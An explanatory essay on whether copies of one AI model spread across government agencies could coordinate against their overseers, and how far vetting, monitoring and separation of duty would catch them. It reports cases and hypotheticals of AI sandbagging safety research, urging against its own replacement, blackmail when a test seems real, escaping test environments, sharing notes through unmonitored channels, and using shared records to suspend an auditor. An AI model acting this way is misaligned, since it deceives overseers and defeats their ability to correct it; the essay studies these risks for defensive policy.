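Even the capable models failed in at least 40% of games when they had only the rules. The smallest Llama usually kept guessing too high and then too low because its agents never settled into different roles. Agents running Qwen3, the only reasoning model, often noticed that the group was oscillating, but then reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing and failed to settle on a guess.

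Success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the main model in the study. But agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, and those that also thought about the other agents kept their roles aligned with the group's goal. In earlier trials with groups of three to fifteen GPT-4.1 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

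There is a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that agents which start out identical and learn in the same way stay identical in symmetric games that reward agents for acting differently from one another, and so settle on a worse outcome than diverse agents could reach. Copies of a fixed model face the same problem of deciding which of them should act differently, although they are not learning in this sense.

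Government posts could partly solve the problem of dividing up roles. Invented biographies raised the success rate of all four models in the table, though only slightly for the smallest, and a post distinguishes a copy more firmly than a biography does. The copy that issues credentials doesn't have to work out who would handle them in a plan. So the separate contexts that make it hard for copies to agree on what to do and when could also make it easier for them to take different roles, if they had already settled both.

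### Would AIs coordinate better than people?

Writers on AI risk disagreed about this long before there were experiments. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on AI, argued that AIs would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans. Two AIs with explicit *utility functions*, which score every outcome by how strongly the AI prefers it, could merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals. They would then need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on such laws for protection. Dai also argued more generally that designers can explore far more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of those minds will be much better at coordinating, and that competition will favour them.

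One early critic thought AIs, like people, would get stuck on how to divide the gains. Dai thought enforcement was the larger obstacle for humans, and pointed to the shirking and infighting in big companies that no agreement can stop. Another critic observed that a program that could copy itself anywhere might find it easy to break a deal, because it would be hard to punish.

In 2023 a sceptic made a fuller case against Dai. The sceptic argued that AIs seemed increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so merging their aims might be no easier than merging those of humans. Letting AIs read one another's code would be like asking people to coordinate by studying each other's brain scans. And if similar training led to cooperation, humans should already be very good at cooperating. Dai answered that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build successors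 whose values were a compromise.

Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment close to the case of government, in which billions of running copies of the mathematician John von Neumann's mind work all over the world and decide that they would do better in charge. The sceptic doubted that the copies would decide anything together, arguing that even near-copies would find it hard to cooperate and that most would end up working for the people who had created them or worked beside them. Kokotajlo also questioned how much cooperation a takeover needs, since the Spanish conquistadors had conquered other peoples while fighting among themselves.

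Several of the obstacles in this dispute are smaller when the AIs are copies of one model. If they all want the same outcome and none wants anything for itself, they have no gains to divide. In the threshold game, a copy that expects enough others to act has no reason to hold back. But a copy may not know which other systems run the same model. The four agencies in the invented country gave their tools different names, and a copy reading a claimant's file would not learn from it that the procurement office uses the same model. If a copy cannot estimate *n*, it can hardly judge whether *k* others will join it.

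The experiments also give the sceptics some support. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help from other agents even though they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 wrote of "leverage" and its "bargaining position" in a setting that had no market. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), language models played investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund whose payout depended on what the others did. The models understood the game, but their different beliefs about it weakened their coordination.

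Practice helps models coordinate. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, for most models, groups that interacted repeatedly agreed on a common name for something at least twice as fast as the classic simulation of that process. For two other models, the groups never agreed. Copies in separate agencies would get this practice only if something connected them.

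### Joint acts that need no messages

The most plausible joint act is for every copy to do the same simple thing after the same public event. Suppose the government in the invented country announces that it will replace the model next spring. Every copy that drafts advice on the change learns of it from the papers it is given. If the model has an aim that replacement would frustrate, each copy can infer that the others have the same reason to act, and that the obvious step is to stress the risks of changing supplier. The copies can take the announcement as their cue and don't have to divide up the work. Ministers might dismiss one such memo, but would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from sixty offices that seemed to have reached it separately.

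Even this needs an aim that is present in nearly every context, and Anthropic's tests found no evidence of one in Opus 4.6. A shared habit of overstating the risks of change could produce the same sixty memos without any such aim, and officials reading them would struggle to tell the difference. Joint inaction is easier still, because doing nothing takes no skill and hardly any timing.

Plans with several steps are much less plausible. To protect the favoured supplier from the auditor, the identity copy would have to suspend the auditor's credential, and it could not learn from any public event which of several million credentials to suspend, or when. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at guessing what their copies would do. But however well a copy reasons, it cannot deduce the auditor's name from its weights. It would have to get the name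 from another copy, an official, or a record that both copies can read.

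## Do separate contexts, roles and permissions keep copies apart?

The case for treating the copies as separate is that each can act only on the information in its context and only through the permissions of its post, even though shared weights may give them all the same dispositions. In the invented country, the auditor is safe from the identity copy as long as nothing in that copy's context connects the auditor with the favoured supplier. The benefits copy can delay a pension but has no access to tenders, and if it misbehaves, the benefits office can switch it off without asking the other three agencies.

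Training also gives the copies little practice working together. Developers usually score each instance on its own task, so an instance that handles tax isn't rewarded for helping one that handles policing.

### What two copies have in common

Suppose a tax agency and a police force use the same version of a model. Whether their copies are "the same AI" depends on what one compares.

| Basis of comparison | Meaning | Do the tax copy and the police copy share it? |
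|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed | Yes. If the police fine-tuned theirs, the copies would share only their original training |
| Context | The text that an instance can see | No, apart from standard instructions or laws that both receive |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads | Only for text that opens both contexts word for word |
| Memory | Notes or files that outlast a single task | Only if both can use the same store |
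| Reward | The score that training gave for a piece of work | Probably not, unless the developer trained instances in teams |
| Role in training | The kind of task, with its own incentives, that the work resembles | Partly, since both do office work for an employer |

Copies that share weights have similar habits. Because they also share a training history, they are more likely to have similar misaligned goals, if they have any. Their internal representations match too, which could make it easier for one copy to recognise a signal or a hidden message from another.

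Models of the usual kind read from left to right, so two contexts that begin with the same text produce the same activations for that text. If every agency's instructions begin with the same government preamble, copies in two agencies have identical activations until the preamble ends. Those activations depend only on the preamble, so they don't pass information between the agencies, such as the contents of a taxpayer's file.

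The link is real when a model reviews its own work in the same conversation. Suppose the tax copy drafts a decision and the agency then asks it to check the draft for errors. The activations from the drafting stage are still available during the check, including any trace of a reason for slanting the decision. The agency can break this link by starting a new conversation and putting new instructions before the draft, because activations depend on all the text before them.

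A developer could also train copies to act more as a team by giving two instances different parts of a problem and rewarding both only when their combined answer is right. Each would then learn to work towards the joint result. It is less clear how much it matters whether copies shared a role in training. A model may learn to behave one way when writing code and another when criticising it, provided it can tell the two tasks apart. Writing a tax assessment and writing a police report are probably more similar tasks than those two.

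On most of these comparisons, the tax copy and the police copy are separate. Shared memory could change this most. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, its instances can gather new knowledge or develop a plan over time only through what they store and read back. Whether the tax agency and the police share that storage depends on how the government builds its systems, and the model's developer may have no say.

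### A grove with one root system

A person's body, memory and motives go together, so people seldom need to ask which of them make up the individual. Plants are a better comparison for AI. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks with identical genes and a single root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth. Grafting makes the individual even harder to identify, because it joins a branch of one apple tree to the trunk of another. An agency does something similar if it replaces its model but gives the new one the old one's notes.

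Thinking of a model as if it were a human individual can make it seem more consistent than it is. A person with a strong aim usually carries it from one job to the next, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its context and on who it appears to be dealing with. A goal that a model shows in a contrived ethical dilemma may be absent when it works in a benefits office. This objection applies to Cotra's story, in which one "Alex" pursues its interests through a vast number of copies.

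The same ideas can make copies seem more independent than they are. Two officials who have never met usually have different upbringings and interests, whereas two copies share the same training, and tacit coordination does not require a meeting. Someone who pictures the copies as four officials in four buildings will look for messages between them and may overlook their shared training.

### One model in every institution

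If roles and rules strongly shape what a copy does, the design of an administration could matter more than the choice of model. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested this idea with each of six models in simulated governments, where AI agents played institutions such as the treasury, the parliament and the courts. At each step, an agent read the state of the simulated world and its recent history, then wrote what it would do. A controlling program, the game master, passed on messages and worked out the results, but did not introduce any corruption itself.

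The governments followed three templates. The "communist" one had 21 agents and concentrated power in a small leadership and a central planning body. The "socialist" one had 23 agents, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The "federal" one had 28 agents in separate branches modelled on those of the United States. The names refer to sets of rules in a simulation, and the results do not measure any real country.

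A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged 28,112 transcript segments, looking for abuse of public power for private benefit. A run counted as a governance failure if any segment crossed the threshold. The table shows the share of runs that failed.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
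| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-5 mini and Claude, the rules mattered more than the choice of model. The two models' average failure rate was 20% under the socialist template and about 78% under the federal one. Averaged over the templates, GPT-5 mini failed in 64% of runs and Claude in 43%, a much smaller difference. None of Claude's runs under the socialist template contained severe corruption, compared with 40% under the federal one.

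Across all six models, however, the averages vary more between models (43% to 100%) than between templates (68% to 89%). Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru limit their claim to models that do not already fail almost every time, and they suggest that a capable enough model can overwhelm any institution. That explanation is hard to accept because the model that produced severe corruption in every run was the 4B version of Qwen, a small model far less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

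The numbers are also rough. Each figure in the table comes from 8 to 12 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 mini's 30% spans 7% to 65%. When people checked 200 segments, they agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge had flagged 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. All the results come from one simulation framework, whose game master may have affected them.

The templates differ in many ways, so it is unclear which rules made the difference. The paper credits distributed oversight for the low rates under the socialist template. But the federal template also had courts, a legislature and an audit office, and Claude did worse under it than under any other template. The political labels do not seem to explain the failures, since GPT-5 mini showed the same broad pattern after the researchers removed the labels.

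The experiment gives the separateness view some support, because the same weights produced very different behavior under different rules. But it does not test whether separate contexts keep copies apart, because every agent read the same state of the world and the same history, and so saw what the other institutions had done.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose building on this dependence on rules. They want safety to rest less on training and more on the rules around AI agents, such as who may act, what others can observe, and which acts are penalized. Their paper contains no experiment. They also warn that agents that pass their tests individually can drift into collusion once they interact, and that auditing one agent at a time would not reveal it.

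### Records that one copy writes and another reads

Government offices do much of their business through shared records. The benefits office enters a decision in a case file, the tax agency reads the person's income from that file, and the police take an address from a register that another office keeps. If AI copies do this work, each copy reads what others have written.

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) point out that one agent can influence another whenever it can change something the other will observe. A place becomes a channel if one agent can write a lasting entry there and another can find it. Messages can be channels, but so can file names, task queues, summaries, priority labels and even delays.

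A record of this kind would solve the identity copy's problem with the auditor. The procurement copy could note in the staff register that the auditor's account shows signs of misuse, an entry that a procurement office might properly make. The identity copy, whose job is to suspend credentials that look fraudulent, would read the note and suspend the auditor's. It would not have to share the procurement copy's aim or know that the two run on the same weights. Records can therefore reduce how much misalignment the copies must share to cause harm, because one misaligned copy can use others that are only doing their jobs.

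*AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) describes an episode at Anthropic in which one agent's written note changed the behaviour of other agents. Several agents shared a notebook while working on a research task. One became concerned that the task amounted to preparing data that could get past safety monitoring. It acknowledged that this was legitimate alignment research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop searching for new techniques and only polish the existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents followed it. The automated scores still looked normal, and it took three days for someone to notice the slow progress and read the notebook.

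These agents shared one task and were supposed to read each other's notes, so they were more closely connected than agents in separate ministries would be. It is also unclear how the note affected the later agents. They may have found its reasoning persuasive or treated it as an instruction, or some might have reached the same decision without it. Researchers could investigate this by rerunning the later agents without the note.

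Agents that are supposed to be isolated have also shared notes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sahoo and Shenk report that during this incident a shared service became an unplanned message board, where agents from separate evaluations kept notes and pooled their discoveries.

Records also connect copies that never run at the same time. An agent that handles a file in March can affect one that opens it in October, after the staff who supervised the first have moved on. Sahoo and Shenk suggest that agents which share records for long enough may develop a shorthand that later reviewers can't decode, much as long-running teams of people do. In their example, a status code normally sends a task to another agent for quick review. If the network fails in a war, a fallback rule might treat the same code as permission to go ahead after a delay. The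 task would then skip a human check that nobody had asked to remove. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on a real administration.

### How far a plan could travel

A misleading note is much simpler than a plan. Anthropic's February argument that misalignment would have trouble spreading unnoticed between copies of Opus 4.6 also covers complex plans, which would have to tell different instances which steps to take and which signals to watch for. Staff or monitors could read such a plan as it passes between instances.

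Anthropic also expected that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which would give someone a chance to discover the plan. The first attempt to share the plan with other copies might fail, or it might make those copies behave so erratically that staff noticed. Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 could reliably hide a complex plan inside ordinary-looking text, even when instances work in the same user session and share a memory.

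These arguments depend on safeguards like the ones inside Anthropic. The company's main automatic monitor checked at least 10% of the prompts that most of its staff gave to its coding tool. For outside customers, the company had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on voluntary reports from users and researchers. A ministry would have to build its own monitoring to get the same protection, and a monitor in one ministry would not cover the receiving end of a message sent to another.

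Anthropic added two qualifications in its April update on Mythos Preview. Models might write text that people cannot interpret or discover channels that nobody monitors, and plans might spread between agents on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic considered both risks low, the second partly because Mythos Preview was not very widely deployed. A government that used one model in most of its posts could not rely on that reason.

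The company's argument is also about large pieces of information, but some harmful messages are tiny. Suppose the national register holds four million credentials. A code of five letters and digits has about 60 million possible values, more than enough to single out the auditor's credential. The register probably contains such a code already, and a clerk who saw it in a file would have no reason to suspect it. Separate contexts are therefore a fairly good barrier to an elaborate plan in a well-monitored administration, but a poor barrier to short, ordinary entries that other offices act on.

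### Permissions that add up

Even if the copies read the same records, their permissions still differ, so the identity copy cannot pay a supplier. But a government that checks each copy's permissions separately may miss what the copies can do together.

Sahoo and Shenk show this with a model of five AI agents that help run a defence computing system. Each agent has a narrow job, such as scheduling work or managing identities. The executive has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI program to stop, and Sahoo and Shenk ask whether the agents' permitted actions could restart it.

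From the normal starting state, no agent can defeat the stop alone. Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents, and 10 of these groups can defeat the stop. The smallest of these 10 has two members.

Emergency powers add up in the same way. The model has four, each approved by a different office. No single power can make the stop fail, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations (counting the one with no powers) are dangerous: two of the six pairs, all four sets of three, and the full set. Each office could therefore approve its own part for a good reason and never see a combination that lets the agents override the government.

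In this model, whether an action is allowed depends on the state of the system, not on who is acting. A group of agents can therefore reach exactly the same states as one agent that holds all of the group's permissions, because that agent could take the same actions in the same order. Dividing permissions among posts restricts each post without restricting what they can do together.

In a payments office, for example, one clerk might be allowed only to add firms to the list of approved suppliers, and another only to pay firms on that list. Neither clerk alone can pay a firm that does not exist, but together they can, just as one clerk with both powers could.

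The agents need not conspire for this to happen. Sahoo and Shenk use "coalition" for any set of agents, even a single agent, whether or not its members cooperate, and the agents in their model have no aims. The actions need not be close together in time either. When agents only add entries and nobody clears them, an entry left over from a routine task can reduce the number of further permissions a failure requires but can never increase it.

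The result comes from a small model that Sahoo and Shenk worked through by hand, without code or experiments. Its agents follow fixed rules and cannot learn, plan or resist. The rules are invented, so 10 out of 31 is not an estimate of how often real systems would fail. Checking agents one at a time would have found the weakness if the reviewer had tested each agent from all six starting states that the model allows, not just the normal one.

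A proposed experiment would help show whether real AI agents behave this way by comparing one agent that has all the permissions with several agents that divide the same permissions among them. Until someone runs it, the safest lesson is Sahoo and Shenk's design recommendation that no operational agent, alone or with others, should decide whether a civilian order is valid, what it covers, or whether it takes priority.

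### Does a second copy count as a second official?

Administrations have long used *separation of duty* to stop one clerk from combining certain powers. For example, whoever adds a supplier to the list may not also approve a payment to it. Permission then depends on who is acting, so one clerk who holds both powers cannot do what two clerks can. Sahoo and Shenk note that such a rule can make dividing work among agents a real protection, which a single agent could never provide. The rule raises the number of agents required for a failure, but does not make the system safe by itself.

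If copies of one model do both clerks' jobs, a system that compares account names will find two different accounts and let the payment through. The five-agent model also counts agents by shared origin, such as a common provider or line of models. The two agents in its smallest dangerous group have the same origin, so they count as one source. Counting by origin helps identify where agents might share a weakness, but it does not measure how often related agents fail together.

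A second copy can catch some of the first copy's mistakes, depending on their cause. If the first copy relied on a forged invoice and the second has the genuine one in its context, the second may well notice the mistake. But if the mistake comes from the weights, which both copies share, the second copy is likely to repeat it. For the same reason, extra signatures add no protection when one misaligned model provides them all.

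Some of the copies' mistakes would probably come from their shared weights and others from their separate contexts. Suppose, with invented figures, that each copy wrongly approves 1% of payments. Half of these errors come from the weights and affect both copies, and half come from that copy's own context. The chance that both copies wrongly approve a payment is then about 0.5% + (0.5% × 0.5%), or roughly one in 200. Two officials who each made independent errors 1% of the time would both wrongly approve only one in 10,000. Adding a second copy halves the risk, but a third or fourth would hardly reduce it further.

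Copies might also protect each other on purpose. A person with a toothpick in each hand can easily stage a fencing match between them but can't easily make it a real contest, because they know what each hand is about to do. Safety schemes that set copies of a model against each other could fail in a similar way.

Anthropic tested for this in Opus 4.6 by making it a monitor in scenarios where a misaligned model might be tempted to overlook another instance's bad behaviour. It found nothing concerning, though the samples were small and an earlier Claude model did most of the grading. It also tested whether models favour work they know is their own. Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own work in ambiguous cases, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference. These results suggest that copies of recent models do not deliberately cover for one another. But the second clerk's copy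 would still approve the false payment if its shared weights led it to miss the same warning sign.

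## Would officials and monitors notice?

A second copy of a model may repeat the first copy's mistake, but an administration has other checks. Officials read some of the files, claimants appeal, auditors take samples, and security software monitors the network. A misaligned model with many posts would have to get past these checks repeatedly, which is the strongest point in favour of oversight.

Suppose each improper act has an independent 1% chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one of 300 acts is then 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Under the same checks, a disloyal official who commits three improper acts in a career would be caught only about 3% of the time. If 1,000 copies of a model commit three each, the chance that all 3,000 acts go undetected is less than one in a trillion.

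Catching one copy may also be enough to expose the rest. If the misalignment is coherent, evidence against one copy also counts against all the others. Even if the flaw appears only under a certain trigger, investigators can search every copy's logs for the same behaviour, which they could never do with the past decisions of a thousand officials.

The result depends heavily on the number of acts, though. A plan that needs only five has a 5% chance of detection. The calculation is therefore more reassuring about the uncoordinated version of the argument, in which slightly biased acts run into the thousands, than about a model that does honest work until a crisis. But a slightly biased act is much harder to recognise than a suspended credential.

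### Where the sum goes wrong

The assumption most likely to fail is that each act has an independent chance of being detected. If every check has the same blind spot, 300 acts are no more likely to be detected than one. Melissa Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a US military college, gives a human example in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). Before the Arab attack of October 1973, Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. But its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone, so they underrated each new report. Graves treats this as a warning about AI that frames evidence for analysts. Repeating the same check does not help either. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed his polygraphs.

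Someone may also see an improper act and take it for an ordinary mistake. Some of the failures that Anthropic simulated in summer 2026, such as altered records and mislabelled transcripts, would look like ordinary mistakes in a busy office. Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 2,000 contain honest errors and 300 are improper. An auditor who finds 1% of each will have 23 bad decisions, and nothing in them will show which three were improper.

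Finally, somebody has to act on what people report. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many of them on evidence from Horizon, accounting software whose faults made money appear to be missing. Hundreds of people noticed the problem, and branch operators reported it for years, but the Post Office treated each report as an isolated case. Many operators recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

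The table adds these problems to the original sum one at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Assumption added | Chance that 300 acts lead to an investigation |
|---|---|
| None: each act has an independent 1% chance of detection | 95% |
| There is a 40% chance that all the checks share a blind spot for this kind of act | 57% |
| People recognise only one detected act in ten as more than a mistake | 16% |
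| Supervisors follow up only one in five of those | 3.5% |

More acts would make up for the last two problems. With 30,000 acts instead of 300, the final figure rises to about 60%, but it cannot go higher, because in the other 40% of cases no check can detect anything. An agency that wants to improve its odds of detection should add a different kind of check before adding more of the same.

### The official who signs

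The oldest check is a person who reads the file before the decision takes effect. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called this "untenable". Will reports that Rojas was speaking of lost staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". Officials would then learn what the AI had done largely from its own account.

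Rojas attached the conditions that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These are sensible limits on an agent's access, and they would help if an agent connected to a system it had no reason to use, but officials can't tell from network monitoring whether a claim should have been refused. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued that humans should stay in the loop because whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

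Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US civilian agencies to test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, and train the people who run it. Agencies must also provide human oversight suited to the use, a way for people to appeal, and a failsafe where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. The rules do not cover national security systems or specify how long a reviewer should spend on a file. An official with 200 files to review in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If half the team leaves and the workload stays the same, that falls to 72 seconds, and the agency can still report that a human reviewed every case.

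Psychologists have studied people in this position since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with it tended to miss events it failed to point out, and they often followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and found such lapses in experts as well as beginners, especially when people had several tasks at once. Training and instructions did not reliably remove them, so programmes like the State Department's, which now teaches new foreign service officers how they should and should not use AI, may not be enough.

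Omissions that go unnoticed matter most here. An official can verify every sentence in a ministerial brief and still not learn about a report that the AI left out.

But public officials may be less deferential than those volunteers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. The experiments also measured only whether people trusted an algorithm more than an expert, so officials could treat the two alike without checking either.

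Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, looked at 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The benefits office could do this by adding files with known errors to the normal queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would also give the office a measured catch rate to use in the calculation.

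### Rules written for persons

Besides relying on supervisors, governments that worry about disloyal staff vet people before giving them access and watch them afterwards. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues in June 2026 to argue that agencies should do the same with AI. The memorandum reduces the official definitions of insider risk to a two-part test: an insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not the damage is intended.

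For the first part, Pistillo and colleagues point to models on classified networks, and add that a model can acquire the "special understanding" of an organisation that makes human insiders dangerous. For the second, they cite research in which models leaked information to outsiders on moral grounds, committed blackmail and sabotage, and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Models have also secretly widened their own access, lied, and interfered with oversight, which would let an insider do more harm or stay hidden for longer. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments do not show that deployed models will behave this way.

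Existing insider-threat programmes may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues note that section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction on insider threats both refer to "a person", and that the manual for contractors who handle classified material defines insiders as "personnel". They suggest that a model could therefore pose a greater risk than a human in the same post, who is at least monitored under such a programme.

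They make three recommendations. Agencies should

1. test a model adversarially in the circumstances of its particular use, to learn both what it could do with its access and what it tends to do;
2. monitor it continuously, so that they can report and block a misaligned action promptly;
3. adopt control measures, and keep strengthening them, that prevent harm even from a model that has evaded the first two.

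The agencies would also define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how they would contain such a model, revoke its powers and review the case. They would then keep checking whether they can trust the system, instead of deciding only once, when they buy it.

This is good advice, and the rules do have a gap. But the memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues goes too far when it calls the two kinds of insider "functionally indistinguishable", because copies of one model can all be disloyal at once. The programmes it wants to adapt vet individuals, monitor their network use, and speak to those who seem likely to do harm. The memorandum does not discuss what happens to such a programme when a single model makes up most of the workforce.

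Personnel security is also a weaker discipline than its official standing suggests. Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, call it immature and say many of its practices have little evidence behind them. They nonetheless say in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that parts of it apply to AI. They define a human insider as a person who breaks the trust placed in them and may cause harm by doing so, and they note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person".

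Protective measures against insiders include those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Most of the usual checks on an applicant have a rough counterpart for a model, though none fits exactly.

| Check on a person | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| CV | The developer's published description of the model and its test results |
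| Criminal record | A register of past misbehaviour, which a public body could keep |
| Nationality | Where, and by whom, the model was designed and trained |
| Suspicious associates | The data it learned from |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of the model's "personality", with patchy results so far |

The second group of measures probably matters more. Most known human insiders became harmful after they joined, and Martin and Mercer describe several ways a model might do the same. New data might change its behaviour, well-meaning staff might gradually alter its instructions, or an outsider might tamper with it. Its access might also grow. Employees often keep their old permissions when they change jobs, and a model might persuade a manager to grant it more by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise. Software that looks for unusual behaviour by human users could also look for it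 in models.

Other parts transfer badly. Security officers ask whether a person means well, and it is unclear what that question means for a model. Deterrence works on people who fear getting caught, so Martin and Mercer apply it only to the outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI. Colleagues are another traditional source of warnings, because they know what a troubled person looks like and can notice when someone has changed. Nobody has comparable experience with models, whose strangeness may hide signs of a problem.

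### One assessment for every post

If a security office vets 1,000 people, ten of whom are disloyal, and catches 90% of the disloyal ones, about one gets through. If one AI model fills all 1,000 posts instead, and the vetting is equally good at catching misalignment, a misaligned model has a 10% chance of getting into every post. The office can afford to spend a thousand times as much on assessing that one model, and it should, but a single miss would still affect all 1,000 posts.

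It is also unclear how far such an assessment applies beyond the use it tested. A person's clearance largely carries over between jobs because their loyalties do, but a model's behaviour depends on its context. The interior ministry can therefore learn only a little about the copy that will suspend credentials from a clean result for the copy that drafts benefits decisions. Apollo's first recommendation, to test each use separately, follows from this. An agency would need one assessment of the weights and another for each sensitive post, and a government in a hurry is likely to skip the assessments for individual posts.

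Each new version raises the problem again, because updating a ministry's only model is like replacing its entire staff overnight with close relatives of the old staff. Graves proposes that models, like cleared officers, be reinvestigated periodically, with new checks whenever the training process changes, a laboratory discovers a new kind of failure, or the model gets a different mission. She imagines a counterintelligence officer inside each agency who would know which models had handled which data and helped write which reports. If officials learned after six months that a model had been slanting its analysis, they would have to decide which past judgments to reopen, since the supplier could repair the model but not withdraw the intelligence estimates already issued.

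The largest doubt about vetting is whether a model that suspects a test behaves as it would in real use. In 2025 Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 to consider whether a scenario was a test before acting. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Newer models suspect tests very often. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

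This could undo the main advantage of vetting a model, which is that it can be tested any number of times. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 situations it takes to be real, and never in a test it recognises. If it recognised no tests, 10,000 of them would almost certainly expose it. If it recognised 96%, only 400 would be informative, and the chance of exposing it would drop to 33%.

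The 96% figure does not show that this is happening. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and it may behave well for other reasons. A model that suspected tests everywhere, including on the job, might even behave well everywhere. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work. Agencies have an advantage over developers here because they can test with real files, in the real system, when the model has real work to do.

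### Watching a model at work

Monitoring does not need the model to mistake a test for reality, since it looks at the real work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of a system as how far one can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its output and other evidence. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so the usual monitor is another AI. It reads what the agent does, the reasoning that the agent writes down as it works, or both, and can block an action or call a human. (Whether the monitor should be a different model from the one it watches is a separate matter.)

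In May 2026 AISI warned that the properties this kind of oversight depends on were likely to weaken. It then tracked them in the models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models also more often went unnoticed by a monitor that saw only their actions. The models were following instructions, so this result is evidence of their ability, not their inclination. AISI also says that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

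This may affect office work sooner than research. If a model can solve a difficult problem without written reasoning, it can certainly decide which of forty overnight reports to leave out of a brief, and a monitor would see only the finished brief. Administrative misconduct also lacks a clear boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after its agents reached real systems during tests. The classifier recognises attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A ministry could use something similar to stop a copy from reaching systems outside its remit, but a copy handling benefits that asks a claimant for one more document is doing something its post allows. In 2026, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed similar conduct by a model that did worse work than it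 could have on some safety research.

Other evidence may partly make up for the loss. Graves describes a technique from Anthropic that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said so in their output. The translation is partial, but no security service has had anything like it for a human officer. Graves argues that an agency would find it hard to defend choosing not to inspect a trusted model when it could. Many agencies could not inspect a model this way themselves, because they use models on a supplier's servers and have no access to the weights.

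### How long it took to notice

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unintended actions on government websites. The agents held no post in any of the agencies and reached the sites over the open internet, during training, testing or the companies' own use. The incidents are therefore little guide to what an insider could do, but they are the best public evidence of how quickly anyone notices such actions.

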